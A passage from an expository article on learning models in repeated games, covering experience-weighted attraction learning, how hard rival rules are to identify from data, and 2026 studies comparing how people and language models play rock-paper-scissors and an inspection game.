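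The model also needs the missed payoffs as an input, and people do not always know them. Ho, Wang and Camerer, in *Individual Differences in EWA Learning with Partial Payoff Information*, studied games in which players know only the set of payoffs that an unplayed action might have given. They tried assuming that players substitute the last payoff they got from that action, average the possible payoffs, or somehow guess the right one, and each assumption improved the model's predictions. When they estimated the model for individual players, the players fell into two groups, neither of which matched traditional reinforcement or belief learning.

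### Why the rules are hard to tell apart

Experiments cannot distinguish these rules in some games. In matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1, a player with δ = 1 who wins with heads adds 1 to heads and −1 to tails, so the difference between them grows by 2. A player with δ = 0 adds 1 to heads and nothing to tails, so the difference grows by 1. After a loss with heads, the difference falls by the same amounts. Softmax choice depends only on the difference, so if the second player responds twice as strongly to it and both start with equal attractions, they choose with identical probabilities in every round. If the experimenter pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the rules can be distinguished, because the player with δ = 0 no longer reacts to losses.

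Even when the rules make different predictions, a short experiment may not show which rule is right. Suppose one rule predicts that a person will choose heads with probability 0.6 in every round, another predicts 0.5, and the first is right. After 40 rounds, the person's choices are typically only 2.2 times as likely under the right rule as under the other. Pooling the choices of 20 people raises this ratio to about ten million, but only if they all use the same rule, and Cheung and Friedman's players used different ones.

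Critics of Camerer and Ho's model also objected that it had too many parameters, which makes a good fit less impressive. *Self-tuning* versions of the model answer this by fixing some parameters and calculating others from experience. As *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (2025) sets out, φ becomes

φ(t) = 1 − ½ Σ_k (h_k − r_k)²

where h_k is the share of all rounds in which the opponent played action k, and r_k is the same share for the latest play. If an opponent shows heads nine times and then tails, φ drops to 0.19, and the player discards most of the past. If the tenth coin is also heads, φ stays at 1. According to *Self-tuning experience weighted attraction learning in games*, players in this model can shift from fictitious play towards reinforcement as they near equilibrium and learn to ignore inferior missed payoffs.

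Ho, Camerer and Chong, in *The Economics of Learning Models*, tested the self-tuning version, which has one free parameter, on seven games. It predicted behaviour in new games as well as the original did, and reliably better than an equilibrium benchmark. This answers the complaint about parameters well, since a model that fit one data set by luck would be unlikely to predict new games. It only partly answers the identification problem, because two rules that behave alike will also predict new games equally well.

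### Two analyses from 2026

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 129,087 rock-paper-scissors choices that 411 people made against computer opponents whose play followed exploitable patterns. They searched for short programs that predict the next choice, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs. The resulting program predicted people's choices significantly better than a version of Camerer and Ho's model with separate attractions for each recent history, and about as well as a neural network.

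The simplest program that fit people's play well has two parts. One learns the value of each move from payoffs, separately for each combination of moves in the previous round. The other counts how often the opponent has played each move. Payoff learning and belief learning therefore both appear again, although neither was in the search's starting program. Wang and colleagues treat the program as a hypothesis about the average person and do not claim that people reason this way.

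The program may explain why people learn some patterns slowly. For example, an opponent that always plays the move that beats its own previous one plays rock, paper and scissors equally often, so counting its moves doesn't help predict the next one. The payoff-learning part can still learn the pattern, but it has to try moves after each of the nine possible combinations.

*Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studied 67 people in an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Each person played 150 rounds as the employee against an adaptive computer opponent that they believed was another person. The study compared reinforcement learning, fictitious play, a fixed mixed strategy and "influence play", in which a player also anticipates how their own choices will change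 the opponent's.

Influence play fit best, but its lead over the fixed strategy, which involves no learning, was 2.3 standard errors, a modest margin for about 10,000 choices. If people anticipate their opponents' reactions, as influence play assumes, they are not using an uncoupled rule, because they need some idea of what their opponents want.

### People and designed agents

Human data describe what people do, including their mistakes, so a designer can't rely on them to choose which rule to install. For example, a weight of 0.5 on missed payoffs may describe people accurately but work poorly in a radio.

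The data are more useful to a designer whose agent will play against people. The designer should expect opponents who differ from each other and who may never stop reacting to recent rounds. A person with γ = 0.5 gives the latest action half the total weight however long the game lasts. The theorem of Arslantas and colleagues for mixed rules does not cover this person, because it requires every player's steps to shrink to zero. The guarantee of a no-regret rule such as EXP3 still holds against this person.

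Experiments with people are also too short to check the proven rates at which regret falls. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, EXP3's bound on regret is 0.26 per round after 40 rounds and 0.10 after 300. A rule with that guarantee could look the same as one without it for the whole session.

People are also not reliable stand-ins for agents built on language models. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the program fitted to people predicted the models' choices worse than programs found for the models themselves, and those programs were worse than the human one at predicting people's choices. Google's Gemini 2.5 models and OpenAI's GPT 5.1, which were recent when the study began, won more often than people. The programs found for these models tracked which move the opponent tends to play after its previous move.

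A short instruction can also change how a language model plays. When Sohail and colleagues asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, to predict the employer's choice before each move, its average payoff in the inspection game rose from 18.5 to 27.8 points per round, about what people earned.
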